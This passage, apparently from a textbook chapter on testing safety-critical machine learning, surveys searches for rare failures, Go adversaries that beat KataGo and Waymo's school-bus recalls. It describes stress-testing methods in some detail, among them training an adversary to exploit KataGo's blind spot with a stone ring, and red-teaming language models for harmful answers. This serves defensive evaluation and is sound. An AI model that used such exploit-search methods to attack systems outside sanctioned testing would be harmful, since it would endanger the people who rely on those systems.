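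Some of the groups will have high error rates just by chance. Suppose a network gets a random 5% of images wrong, and a search divides the images into 100 groups of 20. One or two of the groups will probably have an error rate of 20% or more. Developers should therefore collect new images that fit a group's description and check whether the error rate is still high. Grouping also can't reveal a weakness in situations that are missing from the labelled data.

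### Generating harder versions of an image

An image generator can supply some of the missing situations. In *Discovering Bugs in Vision Models using Off-the-shelf Image Generation and Captioning*, Wiles, Albuquerque and Gowal (2022) generated many pictures of a class and collected the ones a classifier got wrong. They clustered these pictures and had a captioning model describe each cluster. They then generated new pictures from each description to check whether the classifier failed on them more often than usual.

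Sivakumar, Ferraro and Gokhale (2026), in *Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone*, make pictures harder over several rounds. They want images that differ more from the originals than adversarial perturbations do, but less than a new kind of image, such as a sketch. For a dragonfly, the method works like this:

1. Start with the caption "a photo of a dragonfly" and ask a language model for ten edits. Each edit adds another object, changes the dragonfly's appearance or changes the setting.
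2. Discard any caption that a second language model finds too improbable.
3. Generate an image from each remaining caption, and discard it if an object detector finds no dragonfly.
4. Run a classifier, such as ResNet-50, on the images, and keep the caption whose image produces the highest loss.
5. Add another edit to that caption and repeat, for up to three rounds.

One search ended with a dragonfly perched on a porcelain teacup and surrounded by tiny orbiting planets, against a blurred pond. The second step evidently checks whether a caption reads like normal text, but not whether a camera could record the scene.

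The edited images lowered the accuracy of image classifiers by about 45%. In one comparison of four ImageNet classifiers, average accuracy was 77.0% after one round of edits, 49.5% after two and 24.0% after three. On questions about images, accuracy fell by about 23% for eight vision-language models, from families including Qwen, Gemma and Muse. The test included no GPT, Claude or Gemini models. Neither adversarial training nor training methods designed for shifted data helped much.

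Generated pictures without the edits lowered accuracy by no more than 1%, so the artificial look of the images doesn't explain the drop. Faulty images explain some of the drop. When people checked 699 generated pictures, they found 79 that the detector had accepted although the object was missing, which is at least 13% of the pictures it accepted. The fourth step probably makes the problem worse, since an image with no dragonfly is likely to produce a high loss.

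The search found weaknesses that different models share. For each of six classifiers with different designs and training, an edit with a hot-air balloon was the hardest version of 569 images. Three models not used in the search were 11.9 percentage points less accurate on these edits than on other versions of the same images.

A search like this can find failures only on images that its generator can produce and its instructions allow. Sivakumar and colleagues told the language model not to change the image's style, so their search could not find failures on cartoons. A developer who relied on it would also miss failures caused by a damaged lens.

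### Training a program to look for failures

A search can also learn from the failures it has already found, but a good model fails so rarely that the search has little to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) tested agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated human body. To get more failures, the researchers used earlier versions of each agent, saved during training, which failed more often. A network learned from these failures to predict which starting situations were dangerous, and the researchers then tested the finished agent in those situations. The search took minutes to hours, while random testing took days.

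Sagar, Taparia and Senanayake (2024), in *Failures Are Fated, But Can Be Faded*, used reinforcement learning to train a program to find alterations that make an image classifier fail. For each image, the program picks one of 125 combinations of rotation, darkening and colour saturation. It earns a reward if the classifier mislabels the altered image, with a larger reward for a more confident mistake, and loses a point if the classifier is right. After this broad search, a person can pick a region to search in small steps to find where the failures begin.

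The same approach works on other models if the researchers change the list of actions. The searcher could delete words or add misspellings when testing programs that summarise text, and it chose words for the prompt when testing an image generator.

| Model tested | Failures found by random search | Failures found by the trained searcher |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, image classifier | 33 | 499 |
| ResNet-50, image classifier | 22 | 153 |
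| EfficientNetV2, image classifier | 13 | 109 |
| BART, text summariser | 35 | 109 |
| Stable Diffusion, image generator | 31 | 85 |

These counts are a better measure of how quickly each method finds failures than of how varied those failures are. The trained searcher concentrated on fewer actions than random search did, so many of its extra failures probably repeat the same few weaknesses.

Sagar and colleagues then trained each model further on the weakness that a person had chosen. That weakness shrank, but another became the most common. BART had failed most often when the searcher deleted a random word, and after the training it failed most often when the searcher repeated one. The training can still be an improvement if the new weakness is milder or less likely to matter in use.

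The search can't determine which failures matter, because it has no data on how common each situation is. Sagar and colleagues give the example of a vehicle whose object detector fails equally often in snow and in rain. In a tropical city, only the failures in rain matter. A person has to supply that information, or the developers need a way to estimate how often each failure will occur.

### Estimating the probability of a rare failure

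*Importance sampling* tests dangerous situations more often than they occur, then corrects for having done so. If the tester draws N inputs, the estimate is

P(failure) ≈ (1/N) Σ fail(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where fail(x) is 1 if the model fails on x and 0 if it doesn't, p(x) is the probability of x in real use, and q(x) is its probability in the test.

Suppose one trip in 10,000 is foggy, and a driving system fails on 10% of foggy trips and no others. It then fails on one trip in 100,000, so a tester would need about 100,000 random trips to find one failure. If the tester instead simulates 1,000 trips and makes half of them foggy, about 50 will end in failure. Fog is 5,000 times as common in this test as in real use, so the tester counts each failure as 1/5,000 of a failure. The 50 failures then count as 0.01 in total, and dividing by the 1,000 trips gives the true failure rate of one in 100,000.

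Uesato, Kumar and colleagues used this correction to estimate the failure rate from their search. It works only if the tester knows how common fog is. If the system also fails when the sun is low, and the test almost never includes a low sun, the estimate will usually be too small, and the tester won't be able to tell from the results.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) extrapolate from a small test to a large deployment. They point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed language models answer billions a day. Because a model's answers vary between runs, they measure each query's *elicitation probability*, the chance p that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability is informative even if every answer in the test was safe.

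They convert each probability to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises. For the highest scores, statistical theory suggests a straight line:

ln(1/n) = aψₙ + b,

where ψₙ is the score that one query in n exceeds. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then read off the score for a larger n. On this line, −ln p shrinks by the same factor each time n grows tenfold. The invented example below has a factor of two.

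| Number of queries | −ln p for the worst query | Probability of a harmful answer to it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8 | 0.03% | Test |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.8% | Test |
| 10,000 | 2 | 13.5% | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 | 36.8% | Forecast |

The researchers tried this on queries asking for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances, using Claude models from 2024. Forecasts of the worst of 90,000 queries, made from 900, were within a factor of ten of the measured probability 86% of the time. Across all test sizes and models, 72% of forecasts were that close. The average error was a factor of about 50, so a minority of forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of a factor of about 250 and underestimated the risk much more often.

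A model can be risky in use even if no single query is. If 100,000 queries each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

1 − (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰˒⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

Jones and colleagues assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker who keeps changing tactics breaks this assumption. A deliberate search works better against such an attacker, but Jones and colleagues note that it can also find failures too rare to occur in practice and miss others outside the area searched. The two methods are therefore most useful together.

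### A Go champion with a blind spot

The most thorough search for a hidden failure took place in the board game Go. Players take turns placing stones to surround territory, and they capture a group of their opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. KataGo, the strongest Go program with public code, learned by playing against itself. It searches possible continuations before each move, and when it searches 4,096 positions per move, it is much stronger than the best human players.

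Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat the Go program KataGo. The adversary played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned from its own moves. It could query KataGo's network for its response to any position, but could not see the network's weights. It started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones once it was winning, because a beginner would lose every game to the full program and learn little.

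The first adversary beat KataGo in 99.9% of games when KataGo played without searching. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the computer rules for counting points. After the researchers added a simple rule about when KataGo could pass, the adversary lost all 1,000 games.

They repeated the training against the repaired program and found a much more serious attack. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, describes how the adversary builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, and then surrounds KataGo's ring of stones from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them. It typically estimates its chance of winning at over 99% until shortly before it loses the ring, often just one move before.

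This adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo when KataGo searched 4,096 positions per move. More searching helped KataGo only a little. At ten million positions, which take more than an hour per move on a good home computer, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. Yet amateurs beat the adversary. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the adversary's strategy from its games and won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo program online, without help from a computer.

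People had used KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. Training the second adversary took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo. Ordinary games, however many, are a kind of random testing, and normal opponents hardly ever build the positions the adversary aims for.

### Repairs that did not hold

In December 2022, KataGo's developers began using positions with such rings to start 0.08% of its practice games. The program soon learned to beat the original adversary, which lost all 50 games against a May 2023 version that searched only 32 positions per move. But after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further against the repaired program, the adversary used a slightly different ring to win 47% of games against KataGo searching 4,096 positions per move.

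In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested later versions of this repair and two other defences. For the first, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the second, they trained a new Go program with a transformer, a network design that compares all parts of the board directly. KataGo's usual design combines information from small neighbourhoods, and they suspected this might make large rings hard to recognise. They trained a new adversary against each defence.

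| Repaired program | Positions searched per move | New adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| New program with a transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, the team's own summary. The repairs did make attacks harder. After the nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of games to the adversaries it had trained against. One new adversary, trained with less than 5% of the computing used for the defended program, won 81% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move, but only 4% when it searched 4,096.

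Most of the successful attacks still used a ring. The adversaries varied its size, its location and the stones inside it, but people find all the versions about equally easy to handle. KataGo had learned to defend against particular rings, but not against rings in general. The search for attacks also uncovered an unrelated weakness, in which the December 2023 version needlessly gives away two stones and the rules then forbid it to recapture. That attack won 91% of games when KataGo searched 512 positions per move.

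Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is part of the cause, because a program whose only opponent shares its blind spot has little reason to explore it. They still think that training on a large enough variety of attacks might work. The obstacle is the computing needed to find the attacks, which in the nine-round defence was 18 times what training against them took. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a search method that needs less computing. It looks for situations that an agent handles badly, without having to train an opponent.

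A better network design may also help. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer layers with KataGo's usual ones, which cut the original adversary's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. But earlier repairs also did well against existing adversaries, so the mixed network should be tested against a new adversary trained to beat it.

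KataGo remains extremely strong in normal play. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat it two games to one in July 2026 (Kwon, 2026), but he needed a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move (*Yangcheng Evening News*, 2026).

The problem in Go also appears in another two-player game. In *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a program trained to exploit its opponents learned to beat the best agent from every standard training method tested. *GPT-Red* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for language models. Those that trained against an attacker that kept learning improved faster and ended up more robust than those that trained against a fixed one.

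## How should a safety-critical model be assessed?

A search for failures can prove that a model has a dangerous weakness, as it did for KataGo, but a search that finds nothing doesn't prove the model is safe. Someone still has to decide whether to let the model drive a car or read a medical scan. Safety engineers start with the harm the whole system could cause, work back to the model, and choose tests relevant to that harm.

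### From hazards to tests

Developers first state the *operational design domain*, the conditions under which the system should work. These can include restrictions on environment, location and time of day, according to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter from the US road-safety regulator to the robotaxi company Waymo. A robotaxi's domain might include city streets in rain but exclude snow.

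A model that performs well inside its domain can fail just outside it. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) describes a racing drone that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew it.

The developers then list hazards, such as "the car drives past a school bus while children are crossing", and trace each one to the model errors that could cause it.

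Every failure mode on the resulting list needs a test and a limit, and the developers should set the limit before they see the test results. Suppose a fleet meets 500,000 stopped school buses a year and the developers accept at most five illegal passes, or one in 100,000 encounters, from all causes together. If five failure modes share this limit equally, each gets one in 500,000. By the rule of three, showing that a single mode stays within its share takes 1.5 million independent encounters without a failure.

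A backup makes the target more realistic. If it catches 99% of the buses that the model misses, the model can miss one in 5,000 and still meet the target, and 15,000 tests without a miss can show that it does. The backup needs about 300 tests without a miss. These must use buses that the model missed, because the backup might fail on the same ones.

The number five cannot be derived from statistics. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* proposes that a robotaxi should be at least as safe as a careful and competent human driver in each specific situation, so good driving elsewhere cannot make up for passing school buses.

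Some failures will get through testing, so the system also needs monitors that run while it is in use. A monitor might check whether the weather is still within the operating domain, or whether the camera and the laser scanner agree. If a check fails, the monitor must trigger a fallback, and the best fallback depends on the situation. A car beside a stopped school bus can stay where it is, but stopping in a motorway lane is dangerous.

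Finally, the developers write a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. They might claim that the car illegally passes fewer than one in 100,000 stopped school buses in one city. They would support this with a claim about each failure mode, the test results behind it, and the assumptions behind the tests, such as that the recordings cover every type of bus in the city. A critic can then challenge a particular assumption, which is hard to do with a single accuracy score. If the software changes or the service moves to a new city, the developers have to check which parts of the argument still hold.

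### A worked example: the stopped school bus

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm, a folding stop sign on its side. The table is a hypothetical example, not any company's actual analysis.

| Failure mode | Trigger | Test | Measure | Consequence | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misses the bus | Low sun, heavy rain, a van in the way | Track drives and simulations in each condition | Share of buses detected too late to stop | Car passes at full speed and may hit a child | Laser scanner; map of bus stops |
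| Sees the bus but misses its signals | Unfamiliar pattern of lights | Recordings of every bus type in service | Missed signals on the worst bus type | Car passes children who are boarding | Treat every stopped school bus as active |
| Doesn't react when the signals come on | Lights start after the car has classified the bus | Pairs of scenes that differ only in the signals | Share of pairs with an unchanged plan | Car keeps going as children get off | Check the signals again in every frame |
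| Stops, then leaves too early | Car infers that it is blocking the bus | Long simulated stops, repeated for every release | Early departures per 10,000 stops | Car hits a child crossing in front | Rule against moving while signals are active |
| Remote assistant wrongly clears the car | Poor video, haste, other drivers passing | Staged questions with known answers | Share of active buses cleared | Car passes with human approval | Second assistant must agree |
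| Misreads an altered stop arm | Dirt, stickers or a deliberate pattern | Real stickers and digital attacks | Share of altered arms recognised | Same as for missed signals | Rely on the lights as well |
| Brakes for no reason | Parked bus, or a bus on a billboard | Drives past both | False stops per 1,000 miles | Car behind runs into it | Brake gently when there is room |

A score for small-perturbation robustness would help with the sixth row at most. Training against small perturbations might worsen the invariance failure in the third row. Worst-group accuracy, with the types of bus as the groups, is the measure needed for the second row.

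Improving the result in one row can also worsen the result in another. A car that treats every stopped school bus as active will miss fewer signals but stop unnecessarily more often, so the developers need limits for both errors.

### Waymo and the school buses

In August 2025, Waymo released software for its driverless taxis with a new method for predicting what other road users will do next. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) explains that the cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking it, and the car could then drive on while the bus's lights were still flashing.

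NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October 2025 after a media report from Atlanta. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), a car with no safety operator approached the bus from a side street and stopped. It then drove around the front of the bus, close to students getting off, and past the extended stop arm.

Waymo's monitoring had also detected an early departure on 22 September, and its engineers identified the cause in October. The company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. On 10 December it filed a recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported 12 related citations, the last on 14 November, and no collisions. According to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo considered its fixes sufficient and declined a request from Texas authorities to suspend service in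 school districts.

By mid-January the Austin school district had counted 24 violations, some of them after the fix, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether a software fix for school bus safety violations was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the fix was complete. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) includes Waymo's reply that it had significantly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March". The article also notes that a query is not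 a finding that the fix failed, and that NHTSA keeps the total number of incidents confidential.

The fact that most incidents came after the fix is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the two periods differ so much in length. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the fix was complete, while the period since then includes up to about 35 school weeks. If there had been 12 incidents before and 13 after, most would have come after the fix, yet the weekly rate would have fallen by almost three quarters. But a fix for this behaviour should have left hardly any incidents. Measuring the change properly requires knowing how many stopped school buses the cars met, a number that NHTSA requested for every vehicle in December 2025 but that the public accounts don't give.

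### Perception, planning or people?

The best-documented cause of the incidents before the fix is a fault in prediction and planning. Waymo described a car that stopped correctly and then drove off. Koopman doubts that this explains every incident, because in many of the videos the car did not visibly stop or even slow down.

A car that never slows may have failed to recognise the bus or its signals, which would be a perception failure. The evidence for this is indirect. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* quotes Waymo saying it had collected data on "various light patterns and conditions" with the school district, which it would probably not need if its cars reliably recognised every bus's lights.

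One incident after the fix involved a human error. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, describes the incident, which happened in Austin on the morning of 12 January 2026. A Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant replied "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

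School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) has an overstated headline, since the NTSB had not yet determined the probable cause. The car's request for human input suggests that its perception was uncertain too, and Waymo's designers had chosen to let the car proceed on a single answer, even if it was wrong. The November change to planning could not have prevented this failure. The public record doesn't show how many of the other later incidents had the same cause.

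Koopman argues that Waymo should have removed stopped school buses from the operational design domain as soon as violations began to accumulate. The cars would then have avoided buses that were picking up or dropping off children, and shut down safely if they met one. Bus stops and their times are public, so this looks feasible. The restriction would have reduced encounters while Waymo worked on the fault, though it would not have made the cars safe around an unexpected bus.

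Waymo's defence was that its cars have 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers. Even if that is right, it is an average over all driving and does not establish that the cars are safe around school buses. Koopman compares violations per car. Austin's 24 violations came from about 200 robotaxis, or 12 per 100 cars, against roughly one per 100 cars for human drivers. This exaggerates the gap, because robotaxis drive much more. NHTSA's figures for October 2025, two million miles a week and an estimated 2,000 cars, work out at 1,000 miles per car per week, perhaps four times what a private car covers. Per mile, the robotaxis would be about three times worse than human drivers, which is still a poor result for a rule this simple.

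### Construction zones

Waymo handled another fault more cautiously. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists six events in Phoenix in April 2026 in which cars drove past ramp-closure signs into freeway construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars got information about closures and responded to them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where crews were working. Waymo restricted freeway driving again, recalled 3,871 vehicles, and began returning to freeways with new software on 25 June.

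According to Waymo, the cars failed to recognise the zones (a perception fault), gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards (a planning fault), or both. The April measures dealt mainly with closures planned in advance, and the fault came back in a form they did not cover, much as KataGo's defences worked only against particular rings. This time, Waymo narrowed the cars' operating domain before changing the software. An earlier recall, reported on 1 May, covered 3,791 vehicles that could slow down and then drive into standing water on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026).

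### What the standards and laws require

Microsoft's list of agent failures drew on *failure mode and effects analysis*, a method much older than machine learning. A team lists how each part of a system could fail, why, and with what effect. It then rates each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The traditional method multiplies the three ratings and deals with the highest products first. A failure rated 10, 2 and 5 scores 100, the same as one rated 4, 5 and 5, even though the first could kill someone. A carmakers' handbook from 2019 therefore replaced the product with a table that gives severity the most weight.

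The method was designed for parts that break. Nobody can usefully list how each of a network's billion weights might fail, so the team has to list the network's functions instead, such as "recognise an extended stop arm".

ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. The early departures are an example, because every component ran as programmed. Developers identify the conditions that trigger such hazards and sort driving scenarios by whether they are known and whether they are hazardous. They must reduce both the known and the unknown hazardous scenarios until they can argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard sets no universal numerical threshold for acceptable risk.

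ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI in road vehicles. Developers derive safety requirements for the AI component, treat its datasets as engineered products with their own requirements, write an assurance argument, and monitor the component after release. The document is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues before there is agreement on a full standard and reviews after three years. Both documents are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them.

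The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. This non-binding guidance covers systems that assist people or work alongside them, but not those that act without human oversight. Applicants have to define the operational domain, show that the training data cover it, demonstrate that the model performs as well on new data as they claim, and monitor whether inputs stay inside the domain. In November 2025 the agency began consulting on formal specifications.

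Article 15 of the EU's AI Act is binding law, but much less specific. High-risk systems must have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must state their systems' accuracy in the instructions. The European Commission's *Article 15* lists adversarial examples among the attacks that providers must guard against. The text reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu sets no numerical threshold, but requires the Commission to encourage others to develop benchmarks and measurement methods. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* identifies legal difficulties in these provisions and in how providers could apply them, given what machine-learning research has found.

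The duties were due to begin in August 2026, but the technical standards were not ready. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* describes an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, that delayed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in hiring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The law also moved machinery to the part of the Act that already covered cars and aircraft, where most of the high-risk rules don't apply directly. Article 15 will therefore apply to robotaxis in Europe only indirectly, through vehicle rules that the EU must write to take the Act's requirements into account.

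### Testing in proportion to use

None of these documents removes the need to estimate how often the system will fail in practice. An *operational profile* lists the situations that a system will meet and how often it will meet them. If situation i makes up a share wᵢ of use and the system fails in it with probability fᵢ, the overall failure rate is

w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + wₙfₙ.

Here is an invented profile for stopped school buses.

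| Conditions | Share of encounters | Failure rate | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear daylight | 80% | 0.01% | 0.008% |
| Low sun | 15% | 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Dark and raining | 5% | 1% | 0.050% |
| All | 100% | | 0.073% |

A test set with equal numbers of each condition would give a failure rate of 0.37%, about five times too high. Testing in proportion to use would put only 50 of 1,000 tests in the dark and rain, where about two thirds of the failures occur. It is better to test the hard conditions heavily and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs in use, as in importance sampling.

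Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021) add robustness tests to this scheme in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation and Operational Profiles*. They divide the input space into small cells, estimate the share of each cell that the classifier gets wrong, and weight that share by how often inputs from the cell occur. A weakness to small changes then counts for more around common inputs than around rare ones. This uses robustness tests more sensibly than a leaderboard score does, but it is difficult to apply to photographs because the input space for even small images has far too many cells to count.

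The weights can also become out of date. When a fleet expands from Phoenix to a rainier city, its profile changes on the first day. The formula also counts every failure equally, so the developers must still multiply by severity or keep the worst outcomes separate.

The National Academies report describes prediction in traffic as an unsolved problem for any method, because rain, snow, roadworks and large events all change how people move. But it is optimistic about the benefits of machine learning, and calls combining it with sensor-equipped infrastructure a "major step forward". The two conclusions are compatible, but only the first is relevant to whether a particular car is ready, because the expected benefits of the technology aren't evidence that one developer's system is safe.

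### How many miles are enough?

A company could skip the analysis and simply drive until the record speaks for itself. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, calculated how far that would be. US roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that a fleet is no worse, without a single death, it must drive

−ln(0.05) / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles.

A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover about 274 million miles. To estimate the death rate to within 20% with 95% confidence, the fleet would have to drive until about 96 people had died, since (1.96/0.2)² ≈ 96. At the death rate for human drivers, that would take 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years for the same hundred cars.

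More common events need far less driving.

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any event to show a rate no worse | Miles to estimate the rate within 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 8.8 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 125 million |
| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 51 million |

In 2016 these distances looked out of reach. NHTSA reports that Waymo's system passed 100 million miles in July 2025 and was adding about two million a week that October. At that pace, the total would have reached about 245 million by early December 2026, and it is probably higher because the fleet has grown. Waymo has driven far enough to estimate its injury rate quite well, and is close to or past the 275 million miles needed for deaths. But that threshold assumes no deaths, and a single one would raise it to about 435 million. At two million miles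 a week, reaching the 8.8 billion miles would still take decades.

Robotaxis should be compared with humans driving on the same streets at the same times, because the human rate includes drunk drivers and fast rural roads, while robotaxis drive mostly in cities.

A more serious difficulty is that the software keeps changing. Koopman argues that most of Waymo's first 100 million miles came from earlier versions and are weak evidence about the current one. The release with the school-bus fault was in wide use for about nine weeks, or some 18 million miles. If the count restarted with every release, 18 million miles without a death would show only that the death rate was below about 17 per 100 million miles, a limit 15 times the human rate. Old miles should still count, because successive versions share most of their design, but they should count for less than new ones, because one update can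 break something that used to work, as the school-bus fault shows. How much less is a matter of judgement, and a safety case should state the weight it assumes.

### Failures that nobody listed

The procedure depends on a list of hazards and failure modes, and no list can be complete, so a finished table does not prove that a system is safe. Before August 2025, for example, few engineers would have listed "new prediction method makes the car act as if it is blocking a school bus". The list is still useful because developers can list outcomes without foreseeing their causes. "Car leaves before the school bus's signals stop" is an obvious entry, and a test that made the car wait beside simulated buses, repeated for every release, might well have caught the fault.

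Some protections, such as a safety margin, work against outcomes nobody foresaw, whatever the cause. A car that brakes firmly after half a second's delay needs about 16 metres to stop from 25 miles per hour, but about 1.5 metres from 5 miles per hour. If it always crept past large stopped vehicles, it would be more likely to avoid hitting a child, even if the software had misclassified everything else. However, journeys would be slower, and on a fast road the car would be at higher risk of being hit from behind.

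Backups also help against unlisted failures, but much less if they make the same errors as the model. For example, a remote assistant who sees the same unclear video as a self-driving car may also struggle to interpret it.

Staged release limits the damage by giving new software to a few cars first. It catches common faults quickly but rare ones slowly. Waymo's 12 citations came over about seven weeks, or 1.7 a week for the fleet. At that rate, a trial on 5% of the cars would have taken about 12 weeks on average to produce the first citation. Developers can speed this up by running the new software in the other cars without letting it drive, and checking every case where it would have acted differently from the old version. They could then immediately spot a decision to pull away from a stopped school bus too early, without putting a child at risk.

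The last protection is to learn quickly from what happens on the road, and crash reports aren't enough for that. None of the school-bus violations in the recall report involved a collision. NHTSA learned of the problem from the media, and cameras on Austin's buses recorded many of the later cases. In a city without such cameras, perhaps only the company would have noticed the same violations. Regulators could require companies to report serious near misses and the number of encounters, so that outsiders can calculate a rate.

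A company can also decide in advance what result will make it stop. Suppose the limit is one illegal pass in 10,000 encounters and the fleet meets 20,000 stopped school buses a week, so the limit allows an average of two passes a week. If the true rate were exactly at the limit, seven or more passes would happen by chance in about one week in 220. Seven is therefore a reasonable threshold for automatically keeping the cars away from school buses while engineers look for the cause. Because the threshold is already set, nobody has to weigh a school district's request against the company's plans for growth.
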